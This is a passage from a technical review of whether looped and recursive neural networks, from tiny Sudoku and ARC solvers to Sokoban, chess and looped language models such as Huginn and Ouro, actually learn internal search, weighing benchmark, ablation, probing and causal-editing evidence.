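In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained HRM, a network of 27 million parameters, on such puzzles. HRM has two transformer modules. The fast module updates its state several times, and then the slow module updates once using the result. A round consists of a few of these cycles, after which the network outputs a complete answer. It can run up to 16 rounds, each starting from the previous round's final hidden state. Training scores the answer after every round.

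HRM also learns to predict whether its current answer is correct and whether continuing would lead to a better one. It stops when the first prediction is higher than the second. Learned stopping therefore provides one component of search, evaluating a candidate answer.

*Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network that alternately updates a working state and its current answer. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) describes a simpler stopping rule for TRM, which stops when a single halting score rises above zero or after 16 rounds.

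Three benchmarks are standard for these models. Sudoku-Extreme contains puzzles on which a conventional solver backtracks 22 times on average. Maze-Hard asks for the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze. In ARC-AGI, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares both models with InfiLoop, the successor it introduces. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

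| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM, without attention | 5 million | 87.4 | – | – | – |
| TRM, with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| InfiLoop | 7 million | 97.9 | 87.4 | 49.1 | 13.6 |

For Sudoku, the networks learned from only 1,000 puzzles and rearranged copies of them. An ordinary eight-layer transformer of HRM's size solved none of the test puzzles after the same training, and 16.9% after training on 3.8 million puzzles. The transformer had far fewer serial steps than HRM, so this comparison can't separate the effect of looping from the effect of depth.

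ARC-AGI-2 was still difficult for small recursive models in October 2026. Li and colleagues list scores on the public tasks, and the highest is about 16%, from the Universal Reasoning Model, a looped transformer with 14 million parameters. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24% on private tasks, according to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. The language models in Li and colleagues' comparison all date from 2025, so it doesn't show how the small solvers rank against the best models of late 2026.

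### What the ablations found

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden tasks and found that it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed or removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

HRM's two-module design mattered little. An ordinary transformer of the same size, run for the same number of rounds, came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that a looped transformer with a single state solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM. However, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) notes that TRM loses 15.5 points on Sudoku-Extreme when its two states become one.

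Repeated rounds mattered much more. Going from one round to two raised HRM's ARC-AGI-1 accuracy by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from using more rounds during training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but run for only one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in TRM, which reached 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.5% after its last. On these tasks, then, the trained networks do little further work in later steps, although the first step can involve several passes through the same layers.

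Extra computation is more useful on Sudoku. In *Less is More*, increasing the depth of each round from 12 to 42 layers raised TRM's accuracy from 73.7% to 87.4%. At the same depth of 42, but with gradients flowing only through the last update, as in HRM, accuracy was 56.5%. The two 42-layer versions had the same architecture and number of serial steps, so the training method alone accounts for the 31-point difference.

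Learned stopping had a small effect on accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that HRM did about as well on Sudoku with learned stopping as with a fixed number of rounds, and used far fewer rounds. ARC Prize found that training with learned stopping improved ARC-AGI scores by at most a few points over always running 16 rounds.

The ARC-AGI scores also depend on data augmentation, in which the researchers rotate, reflect or recolour each task to make variants. For HRM, 300 variants of each task worked almost as well as 1,000, and even 30 came within four percentage points. At test time, the models solve many variants of a task, and a vote outside the network selects among the candidate answers. For TRM, voting over 1,000 variants raised accuracy from 29.25% to 40%.

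Finally, both models train on the example pairs from the tasks they are tested on, though not on the test answers. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on those tasks and left out 560 others, HRM still scored 31%, down from 41%. Each task also has an identifying label, which the network uses to determine what rule to apply. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced TRM's labels with blank or random ones, accuracy fell to zero. Gradient descent seems to find much of each rule during training and associate it with the label. If so, any search for the rule happened mostly in training, as with the image classifiers that Hubinger and colleagues discuss, and ARC-AGI scores are poor evidence that these networks search when they answer.

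### Loops of tens of thousands of layers

Li and colleagues ran their Sudoku networks for up to 24,960 layers, or 960 updates of 26 layers each. Most looped networks replace their hidden state with the block's latest output, which can destroy a correct answer. InfiLoop instead moves part of the way towards the new output:

new state = old state + γ × (block output − old state).

The step size γ lies between 0 and 1. A small learned scorer rates each output as the block produces it, and γ is large when the new output's score is high relative to earlier scores. Older scores gradually count for less.

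If every output had the same score, γ would settle at 0.56. It averaged about 0.40 while a puzzle was unsolved, jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed the solution, and returned to 0.56 within six more updates. γ stayed low on puzzles that the network never solved. The scores were also lower for boards with more errors, with a median of 7.25 for fully correct boards, 2.75 for boards with 20 wrong cells and −0.58 for boards with 33. The network received no information about correctness while solving. Removing the score lowered accuracy by six to seven points.

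This result comes closer than any other on these puzzle solvers to showing the parts of a search. The block proposes boards, the scorer rates them, and the step size determines how much of each one the network keeps. But Li and colleagues built the scorer and the weighting into the architecture, so the network only had to learn what to rate highly. The scorer might also respond to a feature that usually accompanies a correct board, such as how clear-cut the digits are, without checking any rule. And the network blends successive boards into one state, whereas a search would keep some and discard others.

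Very long runs improved InfiLoop's accuracy only slightly. On a fixed sample of puzzles, it was 90.9% after 1,872 layers, 92.4% after 3,744 and 92.7% after 24,960. InfiLoop avoided overthinking, since every puzzle it had solved was still solved 36 updates later, while a retrained TRM lost about 20% of its solutions. The size of InfiLoop's advantage is less certain, because Li and colleagues give inconsistent figures for TRM. In one test, TRM's accuracy falls from 62.2% to 58.1% by 1,872 layers, and in another it is 83.65% at 24,960.

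### Looped networks that choose actions

*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) used a looped transformer to choose actions in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. The transformer stops looping when another pass would hardly change the probabilities it gives each action, or after 16 passes. This stopping rule has no trainable parameters of its own.

The looped network's baseline was an untied transformer made of 16 copies of the same block, each with its own weights, so it had 16 times as many parameters. In Boxoban, a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban in which a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, the looped network succeeded about twice as often. On 20 robot-arm tasks, most of which need less planning, the two were nearly equal, at 69.7% and 68.5%. The networks had the same width and maximum depth, so the Boxoban result supports the view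 that sharing weights helps, though it rests on three seeds.

In games that it won, the looped network also ran more passes when more pushes remained, from an average of about 6 with one push left to more than 10 with 19 left. In games that it lost, the number of passes had no clear relation to the pushes remaining. A version that always ran 16 passes won just as often, so choosing the depth saved time without improving play. Versions with four or eight passes did much worse.

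Rusch and colleagues also proved that adaptive depth can save an unlimited amount of computation. In their construction, most situations are easy and a few are hard, so a network with a fixed number of steps must use as much computation on every easy situation as on the hardest one. Both kinds of network choose the best action every time, so they differ only in how much computation they use.

The longer runs and the wins don't show that the network searches, because dead-end filling also solves larger mazes by running for longer. Probes predicted the next push in an optimal solution more accurately after 16 passes (75%) than after one (50%), but nobody tested whether the network uses this information.

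### From solving Sudoku to searching

Wang and colleagues inspected HRM's intermediate answers and thought its behaviour on Sudoku resembled depth-first search, with backtracking at dead ends. In mazes, it seemed to explore several paths at once and then eliminate some. They did not determine which algorithm the network runs.

The difficulty of the puzzles doesn't settle it either. The figure of 22 backtracks comes from one conventional solver, and a method that makes better deductions would need fewer. A network could also solve Sudoku by refinement. It could start with a rough guess for every cell, change the guesses to reduce conflicts in rows, columns and boxes, and stop when nothing changes. It would then have reached a fixed point without having to hold two boards and choose between them. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* reports that a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise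 into an answer step by step, solves 99.9% of Sudoku-Extreme.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM often behaves like a refiner that gets stuck. On a single puzzle, the error typically drops fast, then stays level for many rounds until it suddenly falls to zero, if it ever does. (Rodrigues and Kang saw errors fall steadily from round to round, but averaging over many puzzles hides such jumps.) During the plateau, the hidden state often stays close to a fixed point that encodes a wrong board. In one example, this board had few conflicts, and moving towards the correct board at first created more. A process that only reduces conflicts would stay at the wrong board, whereas a search with backtracking would abandon it.

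HRM could fail even on a puzzle with one empty cell, which any working search would solve at once. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed this failure and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%. Accuracy reached 96.9% when Ren and Liu also ran ten versions of the network, saved during training, on relabelled copies of each puzzle and took a vote, which again adds a search from outside the network.

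Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons. Guessing can still be a crude form of search if the network generates complete boards one after another, evaluates them and selects the first that meets its stopping rule. However, HRM spends most of its rounds near the same wrong board, a false fixed point, which counts against this interpretation. Both sets of results fit better with Rodrigues and Kang's description of HRM as refining a single solution state while taking the puzzle's constraints into account.

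An experiment could test whether a network refines its answer or searches with backtracking. It would use Sudoku puzzles in which one cell could plausibly hold 3, 7 or 9, but only 9 is correct and the wrong digits lead to a contradiction only after d forced moves. The experimenters would vary d while keeping the number of empty cells and initial conflicts the same, and would start the network from a hidden state that encodes 3 in that cell. A network that backtracks should fill in the consequences of 3, reach the contradiction and then remove those digits together. The removal should come later when d is larger. A network that refines should change cells wherever that reduces conflicts, and should often get stuck if replacing the 3 would at first create more conflicts.

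The experimenters could then compare two runs that show the same board with a 3, where only one run has already rejected 7. If the network remembers rejected candidates, the run that rejected 7 should go straight to 9, while the other may still try 7. Copying the hidden state from the first run into the second should make the second skip 7 as well. A network that refines a single board does not need a record of rejected candidates, so copying the state should not change what it tries next. Random guessing with a check would also fail this test, but it should produce a series of quite different complete boards, which refinement would not.

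## Is what these networks learn really search?

A network that solves hard Sudoku puzzles may be refining a single board, and one that solves huge mazes may be filling in dead ends. To show that a network searches, researchers have to look inside it and find that it represents several candidates, that it evaluates them to select some over others, and that this process causally affects its answer.

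In the eight-hop puzzle, a network that searches outward should represent both node 3 and node x after the third step, and later drop x. If an experimenter deletes node 3 from the hidden state after the third step, the network should no longer find that node 8 is reachable. A network that counts edges would give the same answer to the puzzle but fail all three tests.

A network can also pass some of the tests without searching. It may not use the candidates that can be decoded from it. If editing a hidden state changes the answer, the network uses that state, but the state may hold only one plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. Under its definition, search also requires choosing among several plans by the value of their predicted outcomes. A network can therefore have a plan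 without having searched for it, for example by memorising it.

### Planning in Sokoban

The most closely studied case is a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) introduced this network, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It has three convolutional recurrent layers, each with its own weights. Before every move, it runs through all three layers three times, receiving the board again each time, and it carries its hidden state to the next move.

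DRC learned from rewards alone, without being given a search procedure or a model of the game. It still outperformed networks whose architecture was meant to encourage planning, such as those with a built-in tree structure. An architecture designed to resemble search therefore does not necessarily learn to plan best.

The first sign of planning was that DRC solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before moving. Experimenters can provide this time by making the player stand still at the start of a level while the network keeps running. In tests by Taufeeque and colleagues, six such steps raised the solve rate by 4.7%, and the gain was larger on levels with longer solutions. DRC also learned to gain time by sometimes walking the player in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Making the player stand still for six steps first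 removed about 75% of these early circles. As with the maze networks, a benefit from extra time doesn't establish search.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the network's hidden state. They trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. A probe that read only the hidden state at that square did far better than one that read the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. A similar probe by Taufeeque and colleagues predicted over 90% of box movements up to 50 steps ahead.

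Bush and colleagues then tested whether the plan controls the player. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the hidden state so that it marked the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. When they edited the player's own route at the last layer, the player took the long way in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. Editing a box's route succeeded in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random edits.

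Those levels were simple and handmade. On ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed a box's movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they counted a success in any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level. So DRC has a plan that causally affects its moves.

It is less clear whether the network compares plans. Bush and colleagues think its algorithm resembles a parallel bidirectional search, because the decoded routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In some levels, a direct but blocked route appears first and a longer one later replaces it. They take this as a sign that the network evaluates plans, but their evidence for this consists of examples.

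Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They found no sign that it represents several plans at the same time, and they could not find a value for each plan using probes. The benefit of thinking time also did not depend on how many positions a standard search algorithm, A*, had to examine. Failing to find a value is weak evidence that none exists, and they accept that DRC might search by some other measure.

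### How the Sokoban network extends and prunes its routes

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a candidate or an evaluation. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) made the question more concrete in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by reading much of the algorithm directly from DRC's weights.

DRC's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number on a square means a box or the player will later move from there in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

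The network builds a route as follows:

1. Filters that detect boxes, targets and the player place short pieces of route next to them.
2. Other filters extend each piece one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The filters for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot continue.
3. Obstacles add negative numbers to the path channels. The extension filters carry these numbers back along the route, which deletes its last few steps and lets another route grow.
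4. Where two pieces of route conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

Suppose a wall stands between a box and a target to its right. The route from the box first grows to the right until it reaches the wall. The negative numbers then travel back towards the box, and an upward turn that the straight route had suppressed can replace it. If this new piece meets one growing backward from the target, the box has a complete route.

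This process meets all three requirements for search if pieces of a route count as candidates. Competing pieces exist at the same time, obstacles and relative strength determine which survive, and the survivors determine the moves. Deleting blocked steps resembles dead-end filling, except that DRC deletes parts of a route it proposed. This search is local, among pieces of routes, and the mechanism doesn't predict how good complete plans would be and pick the better one. The weights therefore support Bush and colleagues' account of how routes grow, and they are also consistent with the 2024 conclusion that DRC doesn't compare whole plans by value.

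The description is accurate enough that the researchers could use it to improve the network. They multiplied DRC's extension filters by 1.4, which stabilised longer routes and let it solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards (including the outer walls). Four networks trained from other random starting points had similar channels and filters.

DRC reuses these filters at every pass, which fits the view that repeated weights favour iterative algorithms. However, a network without recurrence also learns a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained a residual network (ResNet) with nine untied convolutional blocks on the same game. A probe predicted its future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5%, compared with 86.4% for DRC on harder levels. F1 combines the share of real movements a probe finds with the share of its predictions that are right. The ResNet's plan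 was complete after a single pass and did not improve as the level went on.

After equal training, DRC solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels and the ResNet solved 59.4%, although DRC has fewer than half as many parameters. This favours the recurrent design, but DRC can also keep refining its plan from one move to the next, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reusing weights from the effect of extra serial steps. It is unknown whether the ResNet prunes and selects pieces of route as DRC does.

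### Look-ahead in chess without recurrence

Chess provides the main counterexample to the claim that search needs recurrence. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters and 15 layers that don't share weights, and it chooses a move in a single pass. Each of the 64 squares has its own hidden state, as each word does in a language model.

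The experiments used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because simple heuristics were less likely to be enough to solve them. In one example, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on the third move, counting both players' moves. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move.

Jenner and colleagues found three kinds of evidence that Leela uses the third move to choose the first:

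- **Patching.** They replaced the hidden state at one square with its state from a slightly altered board. In layer 10, doing this at the third move's destination reduced the probability of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. The effect was much smaller even at the most sensitive of the other squares, apart from the first move's destination and the altered square itself.
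- **Attention.** One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- **Probing.** A simple probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy.

Together these results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead along the line of play it prefers, but they don't show that it compares several lines.

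*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested for such a comparison. In 609 puzzles, Leela gave two first moves about equal probability, and each had its own follow-up. Patching the square of one line's follow-up often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Each line's continuation therefore seems to affect the choice between them, so there is some evidence for all three requirements.

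The comparison covers only two lines with one follow-up each, which is far less than a tree search. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, but the probe for the seventh was not very accurate. Cruz cautions that the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Leela's layout may explain how it can compare lines of play without a loop. Each layer can process two lines at once if they involve different squares, just as a language model can score options at different tokens. In positions with two lines, the layer-12 head seemed to handle each one separately. That head also appears to carry information from the fifth move to the first.

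Training also matters. Leela's network learns to predict how often an explicit tree search will examine each move, so training rewards it for reproducing the results of search in one pass. Leela shows that an untied transformer can learn a limited form of search when trained this way. Without a looped network trained on the same games, we can't tell whether a loop would make this easier.

Even a working look-ahead does not always determine the answer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens, which applies a network's output layers to an earlier hidden state to show what its answer would have been at that point. In 8,648 puzzles, some intermediate layer favoured the winning move, but Leela finally chose another. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead was working much as usual.

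The later layers had shifted towards safer play. Most of the correct moves led to sacrifices, and Leela usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles by steering the hidden states away from concepts associated with safety. A learned preference can override the result of a search, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that a network hasn't searched.

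### Changing answers in a looped language model

Evidence from language models is weaker. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers. It was trained with a varying number of passes through the block, so the closing layers can turn the state after any pass into an answer.

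Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 questions with four possible answers each and recorded the probability of each answer after every one of 30 passes. The probabilities were nearly equal at first, then one answer took the lead, and sometimes another overtook it. On a question about how starfish are classified, "fish" led at first and "echinoderm" later replaced it. Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes in a row and a different one later did the same and finished in the lead. This happened in 32% of cases.

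In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with about a third expected by chance among three wrong options. The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals. Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking than in the rest, but this correlation does not show that the reversals caused the gain.

Huginn's probabilities also took longer to settle on harder questions: they kept changing for 54% more passes when the wrong options were plausible than when those options were obviously unrelated. The abstract describes this as a 54% reduction on the easy questions, but 54% more passes on the hard questions means only about 35% fewer on the easy ones (1 − 1/1.54).

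These results fit a search among four candidates, but they also fit a simpler process in which the network gradually accumulates evidence for the answers the question supplies. Such a network would also start out uncertain, sometimes change its leading answer and take longer when the options are similar. Cui and Ye did not edit the hidden states, so they have no causal evidence that Huginn evaluates one answer and rejects it.

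They also had no untied network for comparison, and the leading answer can change repeatedly even in a network without a loop. In one puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues examined, Leela's layers successively favoured queen moves, captures, checks and a quiet rook move before the final output gave the correct knight sacrifice. An untied language model might therefore switch answers as often as Huginn does.

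Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for ordered steps in the same model and found little sign of them. They gave Huginn short calculations such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer immediately. If it worked step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should have become likely before the final result, 7. On 67 calculations that Huginn got right, both became more likely within the first few passes, and the final result was usually ahead from the start. (The order reversed around the sixth pass in most examples, which they leave to future work.)

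More passes didn't help much either. On school mathematics problems, Huginn's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32, and then levelled off. With written reasoning it was at least 24.9%.

Sesodia and colleagues saw orderly progress in their own looped networks, and they suggest two reasons why Lu and colleagues did not find it in Huginn. The first is that Lu and colleagues read the states with Huginn's own output layers and trained no probes. In Sesodia and colleagues' networks, this kind of readout followed every hop in only one seed for each number of passes, whereas trained probes decoded every hop in most seeds on four-hop questions.

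The second reason is that the networks were trained differently. Huginn's number of passes varies between training steps, and gradients flow through only the last eight. Sesodia and colleagues trained each network with a fixed number of passes, and their task, unlike ordinary text, has one correct node at every step. Lu and colleagues also accept that their tools may have missed subtler structure.

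The two findings about Huginn are compatible, because a model can shift its preference among the answers it has been given without computing intermediate results in order. Neither establishes that Huginn searches, and extra passes help only slightly on mathematics, which suggests that any search it does is limited.

### Breadth-first patterns in latent tokens

The Coconut paper makes a bolder claim, interpreting its model's behaviour as breadth-first search. Coconut feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, and the paper proposes that each of these latent steps holds several possible paths at once. The probabilities read out while the model solved graph puzzles were at first spread over several nodes and later concentrated on those that led to the target.

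Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same pattern without such feedback, in a control network that had the same training curriculum as Coconut but received learned filler tokens in place of its own hidden states. When they kept the feedback but disturbed the curriculum, the pattern reversed. Feedback was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the pattern, and the curriculum seems to have had more influence on it.

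They also removed the latent steps at test time. The table gives accuracy in per cent. CODI, another model with hidden-state feedback, learns by imitating a version of itself that writes out its reasoning.

| Network | Graph puzzles | Without latent steps | Arithmetic | Without latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, disturbed curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
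| Filler tokens, no feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Coconut solves the graph puzzles just as well without the latent steps in which it supposedly searches. But the network may still use those steps when they are present, with another part taking over when they are removed. Aswal and colleagues therefore also gave each network a different puzzle and restored the hidden states from the original one. Restoring the states at the latent steps did nothing to bring back the original answer, while restoring those at the question did. On arithmetic problems, the latent steps had a clear effect in both tests, but solving these problems involves little choice between alternatives.

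Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, reached a similar conclusion by controlling for training data. Coconut had outperformed networks that answer immediately, but it had also learned from worked solutions that those networks never saw. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each network to answer immediately, reason in writing and use latent steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, Coconut's accuracy was the same with latent steps as with immediate answers, and CODI's differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

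The network could still search while it processes the question, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out. It would do so within an ordinary stack of layers, perhaps in a way similar to the path merging that Saparov and colleagues found. The network might also use a shortcut, such as the difference in edge counts that Cheng and Zhang found in the standard version of these puzzles.

### A latent search that passes causal tests

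The best evidence for search in latent steps comes from a network that cannot bypass them. Cheng and Zhang trained two networks with hidden-state feedback and no worked solutions. One can look back at the question when it answers, as Coconut can, while the other, the bottleneck network, must answer from its six latent states alone. They trained both on graphs where the correct candidate was three to six hops from the start, then tested them at seven to twelve hops. Both generalized better than the three variants without feedback, and the bottleneck network did slightly better than the other feedback network. The network that wrote out its reasoning did worst on the longer distances, despite high accuracy within the training range.

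Cheng and Zhang tested for an outward search by making pairs of graphs that differed at a single depth. They swapped the destinations of two edges, one on the correct path and one on a distractor chain, so that the other candidate became the right answer. They then copied one latent state from the altered graph's run into the original run and let that run finish.

In an outward search, a swap near the start should affect early states, and a swap further along should affect only later ones. The bottleneck network showed this pattern. It was less clear in the network that could look back at the question, and absent in one that used pause tokens (identical filler tokens) in place of latent states.

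Cheng and Zhang also found that eight of the bottleneck network's 20 attention heads and feed-forward layers were enough to reproduce the full network's choice in 90.9% of cases at seven to twelve hops. Without those eight, agreement was close to chance, at 52.7%. One attention head looks up edges, a feed-forward layer helps update the record of which nodes are reachable, and several heads compare that record with the two candidates. The network can cover more than one hop per step, which it must do to cover twelve hops in six steps. Running it with five or seven steps hardly changed its accuracy.

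This network comes closest to meeting the full standard. Its states follow the spreading set of reachable nodes, it compares that set with the candidates, and edits to the states change the answer in the predicted way. However, Cheng and Zhang compared overall patterns of similarity between states, which doesn't show that the network represents each distractor node separately, and they didn't report probes for individual distractor branches.

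The contrast with Coconut suggests that feedback alone is not enough to produce step-by-step search. Coconut had the same feedback as the bottleneck network but could also look back at the question, and the evidence that it searched step by step was less clear. The bottleneck blocks the direct route from question to answer, so the network has to put everything it needs into its latent states. This architectural feature affects where a network does its computation, and it is separate from weight sharing.

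The comparison with pause tokens does not isolate the effect of weight sharing either, because the networks also differ in how many layers run in sequence. All of Cheng and Zhang's networks have four layers. The network with pause tokens processes those tokens in parallel, so only four layers run in sequence before it starts to answer. The network with feedback runs through its four layers seven times, for a total of 28 in sequence. A 28-layer network with the same bottleneck but no weight sharing might have learned the same search.

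## Does the difference survive in large language models?

Looping lets a language model match ordinary models with two or three times as many parameters, but it also makes the model do more computation. With the same compute, looped models tend to recall fewer facts than ordinary ones, and results differ across studies on whether they reason better.

### Which model to compare with

Training an ordinary model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. In a looped model, a parameter counts once for every pass that uses it, so

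compute ≈ 6 × (N₁ + r × N₂) × D,

where N₁ is the number of parameters outside the loop, N₂ the number inside it, r the number of passes and D the number of training tokens. Ouro, a looped model released in 2025, runs its 2.6 billion parameters four times. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that its proper rival is an untied model with about 10.4 billion. If Ouro only beats an untied model of its own size, the reason may be that it did four times as much work.

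They apply the same rule to Huginn, multiplying its 3.5 billion parameters by its 32 passes to get 112 billion. That is too high, because only four of Huginn's eight layers repeat. Those four run 32 times and the other four run once, so the model applies 132 layers, about 16 times as many as it stores. Training takes less compute than that count suggests, because gradients flow back through only the last eight passes.

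Comparing models at equal compute doesn't isolate the effect of weight sharing. An untied model with 10.4 billion parameters can store four times as many facts as Ouro, which gives it an advantage on any question that tests memory.

### Huginn and Ouro

Lu and colleagues found that extra passes through the loop in Huginn (2025) barely improved its mathematics, so the model offers little evidence that loops help language models reason.

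Ouro's results are much stronger. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained a 24-layer version with 1.4 billion parameters and a 48-layer version with 2.6 billion. Both run their whole stack four times. Training began with eight passes but became unstable. The table compares their scores, in per cent, with those of larger untied models.

| Model | Training tokens | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | Competition maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) |
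|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 7.7 trillion | 67.4 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 trillion | 73.2 | 71.0 | 59.6 | 77.4 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 7.7 trillion | 74.6 | 80.5 | 90.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 76.6 | 77.7 | 62.3 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion | 72.1 | 78.4 | 83.2 | 46.3 |

Ouro is far ahead of the Qwen models on mathematics and behind them on knowledge, as the weight-reuse argument predicts. Extra compute can't explain this. By the formula above, the larger Ouro used less than a third of the training compute of Qwen3 8B, which was trained on almost five times as many tokens. But the training text also differed. Ouro's later training stages contained a lot of mathematics, code and worked questions, which may explain its lead in mathematics just as well as the loops do.

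Zhu, Wang and colleagues also ran smaller experiments in which they controlled the data. In one, networks with 1 to 40 million parameters memorised biographies of up to 500,000 invented people. The networks stored about two bits per parameter, whether they ran their layers once or four times. If the same ratio holds for large models, the larger Ouro can store about 5 billion bits of facts, while an untied model with the same compute per token can store about 21 billion.

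In another experiment, networks had to work out nested arithmetic expressions, such as (a × b) + c, and give the remainder after division by 23 without writing any steps. The table shows their percentage accuracy on the longest expressions in each of three training sets.

| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 untied layers | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 6 layers, looped twice | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
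| 3 layers, looped four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 2 layers, looped six times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 untied layers | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |

The first four networks apply twelve layers each, so neither serial depth nor compute explains the 57-point gap on the hardest expressions. This is good evidence that sharing weights can make a procedure easier to learn. It is less clear that the untied network learned a different procedure, since it might have caught up with more training or a better learning rate. The task also tests only iteration, not search.

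Running Ouro for longer than it ran in training doesn't help. After further training on worked reasoning, the larger model solved 3% of problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) with one pass, 70% with three and 65% with four, but only 39% with eight.

### Loopie and equal training time

In July 2026, Gao and colleagues released Loopie to show that looping could help at equal compute. Loopie is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The larger version uses about 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time.

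Huginn and Ouro run a whole block of layers before starting again. Loopie runs each layer twice in place, so three layers act in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Gao and colleagues give three reasons for this choice:

- In a comparison of the two orders, repeating in place led to better average scores after about 1.2 trillion training tokens, although it had been slightly worse before that.
- Large training runs spread a model's layers over many chips. Repeating in place keeps both uses of a layer on the same chips, whereas repeating the stack sends the data from the last chips back to the first.
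- A layer that repeats in place probably receives more similar inputs each time. If a 48-layer model repeats its whole stack, layer 3 acts at depths 3 and 51. If the layers repeat in place, it acts at depths 5 and 6.

Repeating each layer before moving to the next has a drawback for search that Gao and colleagues do not discuss, because one step of a search may need several different layers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for graph connectivity, for example, one layer checks the possible connections and the next collects the results. Repeating the two layers as a pair runs another round of the search, but repeating each one separately doesn't.

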